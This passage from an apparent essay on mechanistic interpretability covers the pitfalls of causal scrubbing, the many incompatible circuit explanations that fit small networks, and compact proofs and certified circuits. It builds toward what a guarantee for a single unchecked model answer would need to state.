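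An explanation can also score well because it leaves something out. Suppose a model relies on a rule of thumb and has other parts that suppress the rule where it doesn't apply. On questions where the rule does apply, the suppressing parts only make the model's answers worse, so an explanation that ignores them looks complete. Similarly, an explanation tested on a trusted set of easy questions could miss parts that matter on hard ones.

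*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* describes a third problem, which is that changes in loss can cancel out. If the replacements raise the loss from 1 to 3 on half of the inputs and lower it from 3 to 1 on the other half, the average stays at 2 and the explanation appears perfect. Looking at each input separately would expose this.

Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add detail to an explanation wherever that would hurt its score most. But the group soon gave up this line of research. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that its main contribution was negative, and that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. Another researcher replied that some explanations of toy models had held up well, including one of how a network does modular arithmetic. One of the developers also admitted they were confused about how to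 interpret the scores. We can't tell from a score of 86% on trusted questions whether the other 14% would matter on a new question.

### When several explanations pass

Suppose an explanation does get a perfect score. It may still not be the only one that does. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example with two inputs, *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1. Six parts each compute something, and the network combines their results with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

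| Part | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | *y* |
| 2 and 3 | *x* |
| 4 and 5 | *x* XOR *y* |
| 6 | always 0 |

The network's output is always *y*. Part 1 alone gives the right output, and the other five cancel out. But parts 2 and 4 also give the right output, since *x* XOR (*x* XOR *y*) = *y*, and parts 1, 3, 5 and 6 cancel out. These two circuits share no parts, and no test of their outputs could distinguish them.

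Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that this happens in trained networks too. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is small enough to try every possible circuit. They approached it from both directions:

- **Circuit first.** They ran each circuit without the rest of the network, and 85 circuits gave the right output every time. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.
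- **Algorithm first.** They took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and used interchange interventions to look for them in the network. They found 159 places where one or the other fitted perfectly, and both algorithms fitted somewhere.

Most of these explanations are incompatible, because they attribute different algorithms to the network or put the same algorithm in different places.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

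A search of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s was feasible only in the last few layers, where it found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit for the earlier layers could be combined with any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a toy network may be a poor guide to a language model trained on a huge variety of text, but they think anyone who expects the problem of several explanations fitting the same network to vanish at scale should show why it would. Another option is to choose the simplest explanation, but they found that simplicity didn't single one out, and it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different explanation for having one extra neuron. A third option is to stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that predicts what the network does and lets us control it. Physicists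 similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which give identical predictions.

I think the last reply is right for many purposes but not for this one. Two explanations may both fit every trusted answer, while a new answer is familiar under one and an anomaly under the other. ARC's rule for rare reasons suggests accepting an answer only if every explanation that fits the trusted set also covers it. But with 45,000 explanations for six hidden neurons, a few might fail to cover the answer to almost any new question, and the detector would flag almost everything.

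There is some evidence of looseness in larger models too. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examines six published circuits. In two of them, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit matched the full model.

### Proofs that use an explanation

A proof can't be right by accident, so it avoids one of these problems. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used their understanding of a small network to prove that it usually gives the right answer. The network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and is trained to output the largest. It has one attention head, no MLP, and about 8,300 parameters.

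Their proofs have two parts: a program that reads the network's weights and calculates a minimum accuracy, and a mathematical argument that this minimum never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. The simplest such program runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but the work grows exponentially with input length and soon becomes infeasible.

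The network's mechanism allows a shorter proof. The attention head reads mostly from the largest number and copies what it reads. The weight it puts on a number is multiplied by about 3.4 for each step up in size. Roughly speaking, the network must be right about (5, 20, 40, 7) if it is right about simpler inputs with the same largest number and the same last number, such as (5, 5, 40, 7) and (20, 20, 40, 7). The number of cases to check therefore grows with the cube of the number of possible values for each position, instead of the fourth power.

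This is the most interesting step in the proof for unchecked answers. It uses the network's answers to other inputs, together with a theorem about how the network computes, to show that the network is right about a particular input. Gross and colleagues therefore proved the premise that the shared-mechanism argument usually lacks.

Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst-case errors. Gross and colleagues tried 102 versions on 151 networks, each trained from a different random starting point. The table shows some of the average results.

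| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | About 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Also avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 70.2% | About 2 million |
| The same, without one trick for combining errors | 34.9% | About 2 million |
| Approximate more of the network | 28.3% | About 2 million |

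The trick in the fourth row shows how understanding helps. Suppose the network adds two quantities. When a certain number is low, the quantities are 10 and 0, and when it is high, they are 0 and 10, so the sum is always 10. Taking the worst case for each quantity separately gives 0 + 0 = 0, which is far too pessimistic. If we know that both quantities depend on the same number, we can combine them first and get 10.

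*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations, since more accurate explanations give tighter bounds and simpler ones give shorter proofs. This might help rank rival explanations of the same network, though some could still tie.

The main obstacle to a proof is noise. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices that determine attention, each error was small, but their worst-case limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. For example, the sum of 100 unrelated errors, each either +0.1 or −0.1, is typically about 1 in size, but a proof that uses no information about how the errors are related has to allow for a sum of 10.

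ARC, which helped fund this work, produced a heuristic explanation of the same kind of network. It follows roughly the same reasoning as the second proof in the table but estimates the errors instead of bounding them. The resulting accuracy estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were, but they carry no guarantee.

Even a tight bound on accuracy leaves individual answers uncertain. A guarantee of 95.3% allows for up to about 790,000 wrong answers out of 16.8 million, without identifying them. The second proof does certify particular inputs along the way, but only because "the largest number" has an agreed definition that a computer can check.

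### Circuits with guarantees

The first guarantee Hadad and colleagues prove is that a circuit's output stays within a chosen distance of the full network's for every input in a small region around some given examples. They place a copy of the circuit beside the network, feed both the same input, and use a program called α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the two outputs over the whole region.

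They ran this on small image classifiers and built 100 circuits for each task. For comparison, they built circuits by the usual method, which checks agreement only on sample images.

| Images | Usual circuits that held throughout the region | Certified circuits that did | Time per circuit, usual | Time per circuit, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes |
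| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 100% | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 100% | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 100% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits were only slightly larger than the others. The second column shows that a tiny change to the image often made a circuit and its network give different outputs, so any method that tests a mechanism on samples could miss such differences.

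A second guarantee fixes the input and varies the rest of the network. Under it, the circuit's output stays close to the network's even if the other parts take on any activations they could have had on inputs from a chosen region. This is close to what we would want to know about an unchecked answer, that it depends only on the trusted circuit. Circuits found by the usual methods met the guarantee between 33% and 63% of the time, and certified ones always did.

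But both guarantees cover only small regions. The region around a picture of a cat includes slightly altered copies of it, but usually not photographs of other cats. It is also unclear what the region should be for a mathematical question, since changing one word can change the answer. The guarantees also ensure only that the circuit agrees with the network, and the network may be wrong.

All of these proofs concern very small networks. Llama 3.1 8B, which many of the detectors in earlier sections used, has nearly a million times as many parameters as the network that finds the largest of four numbers. The largest version of Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, about 50 million times as many as that network. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to improve as verification programs do, but acknowledge that these programs remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

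### What a guarantee for one answer would have to state

A guarantee for one unchecked answer would combine pieces of all this work. It would need to state four things:

1. **Which mechanism is meant.** It has to name the parts of the network and the algorithm they carry out, and someone has to fix this description before looking at the new answer.
2. **That the answer came from it.** The output must stay the same when the rest of the network takes on any activations from a stated range, and that range has to be wide enough to include whatever the other parts might do on this question.
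3. **Where the mechanism is right.** This requires a definition of a right answer, and a condition on questions under which the mechanism always gives one.
4. **That this question meets the condition.**

For the adding routine, we can supply all four statements. We could show that a network's answer to 1,234 + 4,321 comes from the three-column routine, regardless of what its other parts do. The routine is right whenever no carry travels more than three columns, and this sum has no carries. For 9,999 + 1, the first three statements are still true, but the fourth is false because the carry travels more than three columns, so we can't certify the answer.

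A weaker guarantee could replace "always" in the third statement with an error rate, but the fourth statement would then have to show that the new question is typical of the questions the error rate describes.

The fourth statement is useful only if it is easier to check than the answer. Looking for carries is only slightly easier than adding. For a long proof, the condition might be that every lemma applies where the model used it, and checking that is most of a referee's job. Lean provides an exact definition of a correct proof, but the shortest guarantee for a single theorem may be a Lean proof of it, and then nobody needs to know how the model found the answer.
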